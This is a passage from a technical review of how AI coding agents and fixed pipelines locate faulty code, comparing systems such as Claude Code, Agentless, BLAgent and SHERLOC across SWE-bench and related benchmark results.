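| Qwen Code | Qwen3-coder-flash | 163 (40.4%) | 109 (27.0%) |

The third column, which Nashid and colleagues call localization success, ranges from 40% to 75%. For the two stronger agents, it partly measures how closely their fixes matched the developers' design, rather than search ability alone. Claude Code repaired at least 108 bugs on which it failed this localization test. The developers fixed one of these, Codec_13, by moving a null-safe comparison between files, which meant changing three files. Claude Code added the null checks directly in the file where the error appeared, and all the tests passed.

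The low scores for Gemini CLI and Qwen Code are more worrying, since these agents also repaired few bugs. All four systems are agents, so an agent loop alone doesn't guarantee a good search. The model probably accounts for much of the gap, but each agent used its own model and tools, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The agents also had more help than an ordinary issue offers. Nashid and colleagues gave them scripts that ran the failing tests and printed full stack traces, which often point close to the fault. The same agents would probably find the faulty code less often from a written report alone.

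### Do richer search tools help?

Codex's result in the multi-hunk study is a reason to doubt that better tools do much to help a model choose its searches. Codex had the highest localization score, and it used 102 different shell commands and no built-in tools. Claude Code used 7 built-in tools and 67 shell commands. But Codex's model, GPT-5, may have been good enough to manage with only a shell.

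*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) removes that problem by giving the same model either a full tool set or only a shell. It tests four models, three from the Nemotron-3 family and Mistral Medium 3.5. With only a shell, every model returned less often to files it had already edited. The average number of these repeat edits per SWE-bench task fell from 3.3 to 0.4 for the smallest Nemotron and from 4.6 to 1.5 for the largest. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the share of file-writing actions that created or replaced a whole file, instead of changing part of it, rose from 28–51% with the full tool set to 57–76% with only a shell.

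The special tools made each action simpler, but the agents often needed more actions. Fewer repeat edits could mean that the shell-only agents got more right the first time, or that they gave up on fixing their mistakes. Edit counts are also only indirect evidence of how well an agent finds the code.

Nashid and colleagues tested search tools more directly. They built Maple, which parses a project and lets an agent look up a class or method by name. They gave it to the two weaker agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, on 82 of the bugs. With Maple, Gemini CLI localized 48 bugs instead of 42 and repaired 47 instead of 39. Qwen Code localized one more bug and repaired two more. Agents' results vary from run to run, so Qwen Code's gains could easily be chance, and some of Gemini CLI's may be too.

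Agents with the same tools can get different results, as they did on the bug Gson_9. The fix adds a method to the `JsonWriter` class. Gemini CLI looked up `JsonWriter`, read the existing methods and made the repair. Qwen Code listed the folders, looked up a different class, `JsonPrimitive`, and returned an empty patch. Maple returns results for whatever query it receives, so it can't help an agent that looks up the wrong class.

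### How agent searches fail

An agent that is free to keep searching can also search badly for a long time. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compares successful and failed runs of three agents, SWE-agent, OpenHands and Prometheus, counting each thought, command and output as a separate step. The table gives the paper's results on Verified, and the last column is calculated from its counts.

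| Agent | Average steps when it succeeded | Average steps when it failed | Failed runs that missed a gold file | Such runs as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 54 | 99 | 85 of 228 (37%) | 17% |
| SWE-agent | 152 | 180 | 68 of 167 (41%) | 14% |
| Prometheus | 147 | 221 | 51 of 155 (33%) | 15% |

All three agents took longer when they failed. A hard bug would lead to both a long search and a failure, so this doesn't show that long searches cause failure. Still, agents often spend the most effort on runs that don't fix the bug. Nashid and colleagues saw the same pattern with Codex, which spent an average of 310 seconds on successful repairs and 1,332 on failed ones.

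#### Going in circles

Prometheus largely identified the cause of pylint-6258, a bug that made the code checker Pylint ignore its list of files to skip. But it kept gathering information about how Pylint handles its settings until it hit a limit, and it never wrote a patch. OpenHands fixed the same bug with one large edit.

Majgaonkar and colleagues describe loops like this but don't count them. The closest figure comes from the multi-hunk study, where three edits in a row, with no compiling or testing in between, made up 11.6% of Gemini CLI's three-command sequences in failed runs and 4.5% in successful ones. Claude Code, by contrast, edited less in failed runs (17.6% of its commands, against 22.6% in successful runs) and searched inside files more (14.6% against 8.9%). It failed on only 29 bugs, so its failed-run percentages come from a small sample.

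#### Stopping early

An agent also has to judge when it has found enough. JacksonDatabind_103, a Java bug, needed similar changes at 26 places in 16 files. Claude Code changed three of those files and stopped. Codex changed four files, two of them wrong. On Closure_157, which needed changes in three files, both agents changed two. Their changes made most of the failing tests pass but broke two others that depended on the third file.

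None of these studies measures how often agents stop too soon. In the runs that He and colleagues recorded, the agent gave a final answer without all the gold files on about 6% of issues, but that figure includes misses with other causes. They also found that the dependency graph predicted the agent's next move poorly, but that gold files the agent hadn't visited tended to be close in the graph to files it had, typically in the nearest 5% of the repository. Checking those neighbours before the agent finishes might catch some of the missing files, though He and colleagues didn't test this.

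#### Staying with a wrong idea

The table shows that agents missed at least one gold file in 33% to 41% of failed runs on Verified, though some may have found one correct file and missed another. Lite is a cleaner test because each task has only one gold file. There, the three agents missed the file in 19% to 28% of failed runs, or 8% to 20% of all runs. Prometheus, which used the older GPT-4o on Lite, had the highest rates. By this measure, most failures happened after the agent had reached the right file.

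Running code doesn't always lead an agent to abandon a wrong idea either. In sympy-12236, a mathematics library returned a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. All three agents reproduced the error. OpenHands and Prometheus both blamed the handling of symbols, and when their changes produced new errors, they added more code to deal with those. Prometheus repeated this several times without questioning its first guess. SWE-agent suspected the division itself and fixed the bug. Xia and colleagues warned about this weak self-correction, which occurred here even though the agents were free to revisit their diagnosis.

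Majgaonkar and colleagues conclude that agents spend as long on wrong files as on right ones. They infer this from failed runs on Lite and Verified, whose average lengths they treat as similar. But Prometheus's failed runs average 136 steps on Lite and 221 on Verified, so the inference looks weak.

#### Finding the bad decision afterwards

Xia and colleagues also complained that an agent's mistakes are hard to trace, and later evidence supports them. Even with 1,900 replays, He and colleagues couldn't identify a single step that reliably changed the outcome. They also had a language model read complete runs and name the step most at fault. In 90% of cases it chose a step that opened or revealed a gold file, although only 41% of all steps did so, and it favoured late steps. The steps it chose are relevant to the bug, but the replays don't confirm that they caused the failure.

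## The case for search within limits

A fixed pipeline can't return to an earlier step, and an open-ended agent can keep searching for too long. Bounded search is meant to avoid both problems by limiting where the model can look, which tools it has or how long it can search. Such limits could save turns because agents spend many of them searching. Tamoyan and colleagues found that, across five models and two agent frameworks, agents spent an average of 18.5 turns, or 48% of the total, locating the fault before writing a first patch.

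### Following links in a code graph

A shell agent works with a repository only as files and text. To find what a function calls, it has to pick a search string and sort through the matches. A code graph records these connections so that the model can follow them directly.

*LocAgent* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) parses the repository into a graph before the search starts. The graph's nodes include files, classes and functions, and its links record relations such as calls and imports. *BLAGENT* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), which tested *LocAgent*, lists three things the model can do with the graph: search for a node by keyword, follow links from a node, and read a node's code.

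On django-12858, the model could search for "ordering", find `_check_ordering` and follow a call link to `get_transform`. From there it would reach `get_lookup`, as the shell agent did. But the call link might be missing, because Python only decides at run time which class's `get_transform` the check will call. A parser has to guess from the name or leave the link out.

CoSIL, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, builds its graph during the search, so it needs no index prepared in advance. It explores broadly at the file level and then follows calls between functions. A pruning step drops directions that look irrelevant before they fill the prompt.

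OrcaLoca, published by Yu and colleagues in the same year, gives each pending search action a priority and runs the most promising one next. For the Django bug, the pending actions might be searching for "E015" and looking through `lookups.py`. OrcaLoca should search for "E015" first because it is the exact error code, and it can still look through `lookups.py` if that search finds nothing. OrcaLoca also prunes code from the prompt according to its distance in the code structure.

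A graph can guide a search, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will end. Al Mamun and Uddin ran LocAgent with Claude-4.6-Sonnet on a $300 budget. It processed 182 of the 300 Lite issues before the money ran out, and only 158 of those runs gave a valid result. The other 24 timed out or used too many tokens, which they attribute to the agent following links in loops.

### A shortlist first

BLAgent, Al Mamun and Uddin's own system, lets the model inspect at most 15 files. A script chooses them by vector search, much as Agentless does, but with changes to both the code chunks and the query.

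The script cuts files at function and class boundaries where it can, and puts the file path at the top of each chunk. An issue that mentions `django.contrib.admin.utils` then has words in common with every chunk of `django/contrib/admin/utils.py`. Adding the paths raised the share of Lite issues whose gold file ranked in the top ten from 70.3% to 87.3%.

A model also rewrites the issue as two queries. One names the classes, functions and modules that are probably involved, and the other contrasts what the program does with what it should do. For each query *q*, a file *f* gets the score of its best chunk *c*:

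score(*q*, *f*) = max sim(*q*, *c*), taken over all chunks *c* in *f*

Taking the maximum means that one closely matching function is enough, even in a long file. BLAgent then merges the top files from both queries into the shortlist.

The model chooses its own steps only at this point. It opens file skeletons one at a time, in any order, and scores the candidates from 0 to 10. A final prompt then asks it to compare the five best files and includes the full code of the functions that matched the queries. This code can show details that the skeletons omit. For example, the model would see the text "E015" if the search had matched `_check_ordering`.

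These are the file-level results on Lite with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI:

| Method | Gold file ranked first | Gold file in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| vector search with the original issue text | 41.7% | 87.3% |
| vector search, then one prompt to rerank the files | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| vector search, then the model inspects and scores skeletons | 68.5% | 89.6% |
| skeleton scoring, then the final prompt with code | 76.2% | 89.9% |
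| full BLAgent, with both rewritten queries | 78.6% | 94.3% |

When the model chose which skeletons to read, it ranked the gold file first on only 1.2 percentage points more issues than a single reranking prompt did. The final prompt, a scripted step, added another 7.7 points. Reading skeletons also kept more gold files in the top ten, but partly because the single prompt often returned fewer than ten files. So with this model, a fixed pipeline could probably get most of BLAgent's accuracy.

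With Claude-4.6-Sonnet, BLAgent ranked the gold file first on 84.3% of issues after the skeleton step and 86.7% after the final prompt. Al Mamun and Uddin don't give a single-prompt result for Claude, so it's unclear how much a stronger model gains from choosing.

The function-level results, also on Lite, are 53.6% for GPT-OSS and 72.6% for Claude. The scoring is lenient because it compares only method names. For example, many Python classes define `__init__`, so naming the wrong class's `__init__` could count as correct.

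BLAgent costs $0.0017 per issue with GPT-OSS and $0.09 with Claude. These figures cover the skeleton step and the final prompt, but not embedding the repository or rewriting the issue. Al Mamun and Uddin say BLAgent is more than 18 times cheaper than LocAgent with the same Claude model. They use a LocAgent cost of $1.65 per attempt, which is its total of $300 divided by 182 attempts. LocAgent's completed runs cost $0.89 each, about ten times as much as BLAgent.

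The accuracy comparison between BLAgent and LocAgent also depends on the unfinished runs. On the same 182 issues, BLAgent ranked the gold file first 90.6% of the time and LocAgent 82.4%. But LocAgent's score seems to count its 24 failed runs as misses. Its top-three score of 86.3% is 157 issues, nearly all of the 158 with a valid result. Among those 158, it ranked the gold file first about 95% of the time. The completed runs may have been on easier issues, so this doesn't show that LocAgent is better at locating bugs. But BLAgent's lead seems to have come largely from finishing its searches, which is the purpose of a limit.

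### Few tools and few turns

SHERLOC lets the model look almost anywhere in the repository, without a shortlist, but restricts what it can do there. Its four tools open a file or a range of lines, search for an exact string, show the folder tree, and list what a file imports and which files import it. The model can't write shell commands or run code. The first prompt contains the issue and the folder tree, minus folders such as documentation that are unlikely to hold the fault.

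The program around the model also handles common mistakes. It suggests the right path when the model gets a file name slightly wrong, repairs malformed tool requests if their meaning is clear, and warns the model about repeated, unproductive calls. After 20 turns, it requires the model to answer from the evidence gathered so far. Most searches end much sooner, and the best model in the study, Qwen3-235B, averaged 4.7 turns on Verified.

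SHERLOC returns a diagnosis with every location. Its five fields cover why the location matters, the root cause, an idea for the fix, dependencies, and the effect on tests. According to the diagnosis for django-12858, the check ignores lookups available through `get_lookup()`, so whoever writes the patch gets the name of the method the fix needs.

Tamoyan and colleagues tested which parts of the system matter by removing them one at a time on 100 issues from SWE-Gym, a separate collection of Python projects. The full system had a file-level F1 of 63.2. The score fell by 7.0 points without the file viewer, 5.0 without the forced final answer, 4.0 without the repair of malformed requests, and only 1.4 without the loop warnings. With 100 issues, each one can change the average by at most one point, so two issues could account for the 1.4-point drop.

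This ablation provides good evidence for the tools but little evidence about the limits. It only tests smaller tool sets, so it can't show whether the same model would do better with a shell or 50 turns. The exception is the forced final answer, which is part of the turn limit and clearly helps. Without it, a model that uses up its turns may return nothing.

### Narrowing the search by running code

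Execution can also shrink the area to search, because code that never runs in a failing example is unlikely to be at fault.

In *XAgent* (Huynh, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2026), a model uses the issue to write two short scripts, one that triggers the bug and one that does something similar but works. XAgent runs both, records each script's function calls as a tree and looks for differences between the trees.

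One example is matplotlib-25433, in which a plot stops responding to the mouse after a slider's callback clears and redraws the figure. Some earlier systems identified the cause as `set_val`, which triggers the bug in the reproduction script, and another changed `on_changed`, which the issue mentions by name. Both functions also run in the working script. The failing script calls 756 functions and the working one calls 758, but only 15 are called in the failing script alone, including `delaxes`, the function the developers fixed.

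The Django bug would be harder for this method. If the working script also defined an ordering rule, it would run `_check_ordering` too, so comparing function names wouldn't single out that function. XAgent also compares the structure of the trees, which may help because the call that creates the E015 message would appear directly below `_check_ordering` in the failing run.

*ISSUEEXEC* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that the project already has. These tests pass despite the bug, so there is no failure to trace, but their names often resemble the language of issues. One issue is a request for "ServerlessV2" support. The name of the function to change, `_get_db_cluster_kwargs`, doesn't mention serverless, but an existing test called `test_create_serverless_db_cluster` runs it. IssueExec finds tests that match the issue, runs them, filters general-purpose code out of the traces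 and searches what remains. Liu and colleagues call this "procedure-based", and it is closer to a fixed pipeline than to an agent.

They estimated the benefit on 340 issues by measuring the search space in bits (log₂ *n* for *n* candidates). Using five matching tests to narrow the search reduced the average from 11.90 bits to 4.17, equivalent to going from about 3,800 candidates to 18. But on 24.41% of the issues, at least one place that needed editing was outside those tests' traces. The estimate used a general embedding model to choose the tests, so the finished system may miss fewer.

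Better test selection has limited benefit because some code has no tests. In a larger sample of 929 issues, complete test suites ran 97.0% of the gold files but only 66.7% of the gold functions.

### Fewer wasted steps, with room to recover

Limits make sense if the steps they remove are mostly wasted. Several agents in the previous section took longer when they failed, so a cap set well above the length of a typical successful search would mostly stop runs that were going to fail anyway.

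A model with a turn limit can still recover from a mistake. If SHERLOC's model opens `lookups.py` first and finds nothing, it has 19 turns left to look elsewhere.

A shortlist leaves much less room to recover from mistakes. BLAgent's model can reassess any of the 15 files on its shortlist, but it can't open any others. A limit on turns is therefore a safer way to preserve an agent's main advantage than a limit on files.

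Turn limits have a drawback too, because some bugs need a long search. JacksonDatabind_103, with changes at 26 places in 16 files, would be difficult to cover in 20 turns. Limits also don't prevent an early mistake from affecting later steps. Al Mamun and Uddin acknowledge that if BLAgent's model selects the wrong file early, the mistake can persist through the rest of its scoring.

### Indexes, parsers and missed files

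Code graphs and vector databases need the same upkeep as the index that Claude Code's developers dropped. *RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this work because it needs no graph of the whole repository, though it still needs a vector index. Its tool runs an ordinary vector search, then parses only the top five files on the spot to show the agent which functions and classes they contain. Chai and colleagues built it because in 44% to 58% of function-level misses in their tests, the agent had found the right file but not the right function. On 560 Python issues, averaged over seven models, the tool raised the share of issues with all the gold functions in the top five from 48.4% to 55.7%. Giving agents just a command that lists a file's functions raised it to 50.9%. Parsing a few files at a time may therefore provide much of what a graph offers.

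Parsers also tie a system to particular languages. SHERLOC's import tool needs a new parser for each language, while its other tools work on any text. BLAgent and RepoNav need to parse code to find function boundaries. IssueExec needs a project whose tests run, and Liu and colleagues excluded issues from their larger sample if fewer than half of the tests ran. `grep` needs neither a parser nor running tests, so it still works on an unusual or half-broken codebase.

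Restricting an agent to a shortlist also brings back a weakness of fixed pipelines, because the agent cannot recover a file that the shortlist omits. With Claude, BLAgent failed to put the gold file in its top ten on 14 of the 300 Lite issues, and in all 14 cases the file was missing from the shortlist. Agentless did far worse, losing 55 issues at its file step, though it used an older model and a list of only three files.

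Ten of the 14 come from SymPy, a mathematics library whose users describe symptoms in words that the faulty code often doesn't contain. One of them is sympy-12236, the polynomial-division bug that SWE-agent fixed.

In five of the 14 cases, the search found the file where the symptom appeared, but the fix belonged in code that file depends on. For django-14997, the shortlist contained `sqlite3/schema.py`, where the crash happens, but the fix was in `ddl_references.py`, which `schema.py` imports. An agent or a graph search could follow that import. Al Mamun and Uddin suggest adding light graph exploration for cases like this.

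Making the list longer would have limited benefit. Al Mamun and Uddin set aside two feature requests and extended the search to 50 files per query for the other 12 issues. This found the right file for eight of them, but the candidate pool grew from 15 files to about 63.

### Switching an index on and off

Most comparisons of these systems change several things at once. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares SuperCoder, a coding agent, with and without two tools that query an index of the repository. The index combines vector search, word matching and a graph of function calls. Everything else stayed the same, including the model, Claude Opus 4.7, and ordinary search tools such as `grep`. The paper also tests OpenCode, a separate agent that relies on `grep`. The test used 91 issues in Go, Java and Python, with three runs of each. Bhola and colleagues work for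 SuperAGI, whose research group develops SuperCoder, so they were testing their own product.

| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| A gold file among the first five files to come up | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Average turns | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |

In SuperCoder, the index produced a statistically significant increase in the resolve rate (*p* = 0.003) and saved about eight turns. This supports the claim that structure removes wasted steps, but it doesn't test the effect of restricting the model, because the agent kept all its other tools.

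The comparison with OpenCode is less favourable to the index. SuperCoder's 5-point lead in resolve rate could be chance (*p* = 0.087). OpenCode also found gold files far more often than SuperCoder did without its index, although both had `grep`. The index is a main tool in SuperCoder's design, so removing it may leave an agent that is unusually poor at searching. The index's gain over a good `grep` agent is probably smaller than the 8.5 points within SuperCoder.

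The file-finding scores also seem to favour the index. Bhola and colleagues rank files by the order in which they come up during a run. They ignore files that appear only in the index's results, but their published rule counts files listed in `grep` output. If both searches return ten files with the gold file eighth, the gold file misses the top five with `grep`, but an agent using the index could open it next, which would rank it first.

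Bhola and colleagues conclude that the index is most worthwhile for changes that span several files. The index improved file finding most when the fix touched three or more files, but it raised the resolve rate for those fixes by only 5.8 points, compared with 11.4 points for single-file fixes. These groups are small, and Bhola and colleagues call the breakdown exploratory.

Counting only model calls, the average cost per issue was about the same with the index ($1.15) as without it ($1.19). Every run started from a fresh copy of the repository, so the agent never had to work with an index from an earlier version of the code.

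## Which design finds the right code more often

A better model would improve any of these systems, so the most useful comparisons run every design on the same model. Few such comparisons seem to include a fixed pipeline. In the two described below, agents find more of the right files than Agentless does.

### Five systems with GPT-5

*ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran Agentless and four agents, all with GPT-5, on 500 hard issues and scored each system against gold context rather than the gold patch.

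The comparison uses 500 tasks from a larger set of 1,136, which covers 66 projects in eight languages. The larger set was drawn from 4,497 tasks in four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Removing duplicates left 3,100. Selection from these favoured issues that few systems on public leaderboards had solved, and issues whose fixes touch many files or distant parts of a project. Tasks that only looked hard, such as renaming a variable across many files, were excluded.

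An annotator marked the gold context by starting from the developers' fix and tracing the functions it calls, the classes it inherits from and the data it uses. For a fix like the one for django-12858, this should lead to `get_lookup`. GPT-5 then wrote five patches using only the marked code. If at least one passed the tests, a second annotator cut whatever seemed unnecessary. If none passed, two more annotators tried in turn and all three agreed on a final version, so some contexts may never have passed this check. The average gold context has four files and 460 lines.

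A different fix for the same bug might need different code. Li and colleagues checked this on 82 tasks with more than one working patch. On average, the contexts for two patches for the same task shared 95% of their combined code. But the patches for each task were equivalent in meaning, so this is weak evidence about fixes that work differently.

Before submitting a patch, an agent had to list the code it had used, and the scores compare this list with the gold context. An agent therefore loses points for gold context it read but didn't list. With GPT-5, mini-SWE-agent left out about 18% of the gold context it had seen.

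In the table, a block is a definition such as a function or class.

| System | File recall | File precision | Block recall | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.645 | 0.606 | 0.301 | 0.312 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 0.609 | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.461 | 0.318 | 0.376 | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.625 | 0.476 | 0.228 | 0.208 | 49.0% |
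| OpenHands | 0.733 | 0.400 | 0.505 | 0.472 | 0.203 | 0.130 | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 0.717 | 0.336 | 0.646 | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.231 | 51.2% |

Agentless has the lowest file recall of the five, 7 points below mini-SWE-agent, which has only a Unix shell. The gap is much wider for blocks, where Agentless finds about half as much of the gold context. This is to be expected, since Agentless selects places to edit and loses the most issues when it chooses functions from skeletons.

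Agentless nevertheless has the best line-level F1, at 0.376, but this lead probably comes from a calculation error. An average F1 can be either the mean of the F1 scores for each issue or a single F1 computed from average recall and average precision. The second method gives exactly 0.376 for Agentless. The other 14 F1 scores in the comparison, including Agentless's own for files and blocks, are all lower than the second method would give, so they seem to come from the first. By the second method, mini-SWE-agent would have a higher line-level F1 than Agentless, at 0.402. Agentless does lead on line precision, but only by 0.318 to 0.301.

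The resolve rates are much closer than the search scores. Mini-SWE-agent fixed ten more of the 500 issues than Agentless did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Are the scaffolds over-engineered?

Li and colleagues conclude that current scaffolds may be over-engineered for finding context. They cite Rich Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-designed ones. In their view, a model with a few shell commands finds much of the code it needs, and more complex systems add overhead without searching better.

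The criticism applies to some designs more than others. SWE-agent and OpenHands give the model special commands, and Prometheus adds a graph of the repository. For all three, recall of gold files is 3 to 5 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's, and they resolve slightly more issues. Their precision and F1 are lower because they also list much more code outside the gold context. Li and colleagues warn against treating low precision as a strict penalty, since code outside a compact reference can still be useful. So for these agents, the results mostly show that the added commands and graph help little. At least two of the researchers, Yue Pan and He Ye, also worked on Prometheus.

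Agentless has lower recall and precision than the shell agent for files, and lower recall for blocks and lines.

Part of the precision gap may reflect how many files Agentless retrieves. It retrieved ten on django-11630, one of the runs that Li and colleagues examined by hand. If that is typical, its file precision would usually stay below 40%, because the average gold context has four files.

The same run shows how the pipeline misses files. The issue concerns error E028, which Django raises when two models use the same database table. Agentless chose five files from `django/db/models/` and five framework configuration files, but not `django/core/checks/model_checks.py`, which produces the error. Its later steps then worked on the wrong files and changed `options.py`. In django-12858, `model_checks.py` would have been a plausible but wrong choice. File names aren't enough to tell when it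 is the right one, but a text search for the error code probably would be.

OpenHands made a different mistake on django-11138, in which Django ignored time-zone settings for some databases. It searched for an SQL function that only MySQL uses, so all its results pointed to the MySQL code. Its folder listing had shown separate directories for SQLite and Oracle, but it never looked at the matching code there. It reproduced the bug in SQLite but fixed it only for MySQL. An agent's first search can limit the code it considers, much as a pipeline's file step does, but the agent can still search again.

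The test also put Agentless at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with its fixed sequence of steps. Xia and colleagues tested Agentless on Python projects, but more than half of the tasks in the full ContextBench set are in other languages. Li and colleagues adapted it by changing the example file names and example patches in its prompts, which may not have been enough. They also favoured issues with scattered edits, which probably suit agents better. But they picked hard issues using leaderboards that probably contain mostly agents, which may have removed many issues that agents find easy.

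### The same comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

An older comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on SWE-bench Lite. The scores are file-level accuracy@1.

| System | Accuracy@1 | Equivalent number of issues, out of 274 |
|---|---|---|
| LocAgent | 77.74% | 213 |
| SWE-agent | 77.37% | 212 |
| OpenHands | 76.28% | 209 |
| Agentless | 72.63% | 199 |

Tamoyan and colleagues list these percentages next to their own results for SHERLOC, but the figures probably come from the LocAgent paper by Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues dropped the 26 of Lite's 300 issues that have no existing function to find, leaving 274. Each percentage matches a whole number of issues out of 274, but none does out of 300. Others have since followed this rule only in part, such as *SWE-Adept* (2026), which drops the 26 issues when scoring functions but keeps all 300 when scoring files.

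If the figures come from the LocAgent paper, it was comparing its own system with rivals. LocAgent beat SWE-agent by only one issue, so the graph made no visible difference to how often the top-ranked file was correct.

Agentless placed the right file first on 10 to 14 fewer of the 274 issues than the agents did. The scores come from single runs, and with this many issues, the sampling error on a score near 75% is about 2.6 percentage points. Every system faced the same issues, so the errors partly cancel when the systems are compared, but the gap is still too small to be certain that the agents are better at finding the right file.

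Accuracy@1 also matters less for Agentless than for an agent. The version that Xia and colleagues tested keeps three files, so if the right one is ranked second, Accuracy@1 counts a miss but Agentless can still find the fault.

Even so, Agentless trails the agents in both the GPT-5 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparisons, which use different issues and different references. So it's fairly likely that agents find the right files more often than Agentless. This doesn't show that they beat fixed pipelines in general, because Agentless dates from 2024 and neither comparison includes the later designs with trained retrieval.

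### A reference made from successful runs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Explore*, avoided most of the hand annotation. They collected runs in which strong models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had fixed an issue, and recorded which lines each run read. They kept only issues with at least two successful runs, which left 848 issues from 203 projects in ten languages, about two thirds of them in Python.

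The reference for an issue started with the lines that all its successful runs had read. If one run read lines 40–80 of a file and another read lines 60–100, only lines 60–80 were included at first. The researchers then used a language model to propose adding lines that only some runs had read but that seemed essential, and they checked the result by hand.

Each system had to return up to five regions of code, ranked by relevance. All the systems below that use a language model ran on GPT-5.4.

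| System | Type | Reference files found | Line recall | Line precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AweAgent | general agent | 68.2% | 14.0% | 57.7% |
| Claude Code | general agent | 66.7% | 15.4% | 59.8% |
| Codex | general agent | 64.9% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| OpenHands | general agent | 64.5% | 17.9% | 48.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | general agent | 64.0% | 15.1% | 53.0% |
| CoSIL | localization system | 54.4% | 78.8% | 58.1% |
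| LocAgent | localization system | 54.0% | 19.1% | 64.2% |
| AutoCodeRover | localization system | 28.0% | 23.3% | 68.0% |
| OrcaLoca | localization system | 12.9% | 3.3% | 29.5% |
| TF-IDF | word matching | 14.0% | 4.9% | 11.7% |
| BM25 | word matching | 7.9% | 2.1% | 5.5% |

The five general agents score almost the same, although some have far more elaborate scaffolds than others. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a simple scaffold is usually enough for searching.

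#### Do agents miss most of the important lines?

The general agents cover only 14% to 19% of the reference lines. The reference contains whatever several runs happened to read. If two agents each print a whole file to look at one function, every line of the file enters the reference unless the later checks remove it. *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, The Decoder's news report on the study, therefore overstates the case when it describes the reference lines as the ones "that actually matter".

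The average SWE-Explore reference has 1,578 lines, more than three times as many as the average gold context in ContextBench, even though ContextBench selected harder issues. A few very long references raise the SWE-Explore average, but its references probably also include many lines that the fix doesn't need.

The required answer format also makes full coverage harder. Judging by their average recall and precision, the general agents returned roughly 400 to 600 lines per issue. Even if all of those lines were in a 1,578-line reference, they would cover only 25% to 38% of it. In ContextBench, where the reference is shorter and agents can list as much code as they like, their line recall was 47% to 61%.

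CoSIL seems to be the exception, with a line recall of 78.8%. Its high recall appears to come mainly from returning more of each file, although Zhang and colleagues credit its search through a code graph. In their own example, scikit-learn-10844, a bug in which a scoring function overflows on large inputs, CoSIL returned five entire files. These contained 81% of the reference lines, but CoSIL's F1 was only 0.05 because nearly everything else in the files was irrelevant. Across all issues, it found a smaller share of the reference files than any general agent did. An agent could also raise its line recall by reporting whole files instead of functions.

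#### Does the reference favour agents?

A reference built from what agents read should favour systems that read the way agents do, as happens in the scikit-learn example. The reference there has 26 lines, 21 in the faulty function and five in a test file. All five general agents returned both files. The four localization systems returned only the file with the faulty function, so they found half of the reference files. These systems look for code to change, and they did find the only file in the gold patch, which leaves out tests.

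The choice of issues also helps agents. SWE-Explore contains only issues that agents solved at least twice, so it would exclude any bug that a pipeline can fix but agents can't. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a valid fix may rely on code that none of their successful runs read.

GPT-5.4 may have a further advantage, since it supplied some of the successful runs and powers every agent in the table. But supplying runs doesn't guarantee a good score. In a separate test of models in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 found 65.5% of the reference files, while Gemini 3 Pro, which also supplied runs, found 36.9%.

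The reference still seems good enough to separate strong searches from very weak ones. Code that several successful runs read is more likely to matter than code that none of them read, and Zhang and colleagues found that systems with better search scores generally led to more repairs when a separate agent could see only the code those systems had selected. The reference is less reliable for ranking general agents against localization systems, because a gap of 10 points in files found could come entirely from tests.

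OrcaLoca's low score may have another cause. Almost none of the regions it returned were irrelevant, yet its average precision was only 29.5%. Zhang and colleagues give an empty answer zero for precision, so OrcaLoca most likely returned nothing on many issues. In that case, the score reflects how often it failed to finish more than where it searched.

#### The missing pipelines

SWE-Explore tests only three fixed methods, all one-shot searches. Two match words and one uses a lightweight embedding model. It doesn't test Agentless or any other pipeline in which a language model chooses the files. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "agentic exploration is a clear step above non-agentic retrieval". Their results support this for these simple methods but provide little evidence about trained rankers such as SWERank.

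Even BM25 seems weaker here than it needs to be. It found only 7.9% of the reference files, though in Caumartin and colleagues' test it placed a gold file in the top five on 67.6% of Verified issues. The two measures differ, because a SWE-Explore reference has 4.3 files on average and a system has to find all of them for full marks. But on the scikit-learn bug, four of BM25's five results came from the project's contribution guide and its templates for issues and pull requests. The fifth was the faulty file, which a script that skipped documentation would have ranked first.

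### A reference from development records

A benchmark can also take its reference answers from what developers did. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) uses records such as code reviews. In one task, a system receives a reviewer's comment and the file it refers to, and has to find the other files the developer changed in response. Other tasks start from a failing test run or a description of a code change.

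Agents look less thorough by this standard. On 287 samples, an agent with an OpenAI model opened none of the needed files 35.2% of the time, and Codex CLI opened none 27% to 29% of the time. When an agent did reach a needed file, it usually did so by its second or third step. Most of these tasks aren't bug reports, and some require only tests, so the figures don't measure how often agents miss the fault in an ordinary issue. They do suggest that agents score better when the files counted as relevant are the ones other agents read.

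None of the methods without an agent was clearly best either. One embedding model ranked the first needed file highest on average, and a larger one found more of the needed files in its top 20 than the others did. A map of the repository's structure did best when the results had to fit in 8,000 tokens.

### The best published scores

Most published results come from researchers who each chose their own model, so a ranking of the results reflects the model as well as the design. These scores are accuracy@1 on SWE-bench Lite. The issue counts for SWERank, SWE-Debate, LocAgent and Agentless are inferred from their percentages.

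| System | Design | Model | Accuracy@1 | Issues scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAgent | bounded search | Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 86.7% | 300 |
| SHERLOC | bounded search | Qwen3-235B | 84.33% | 300 |
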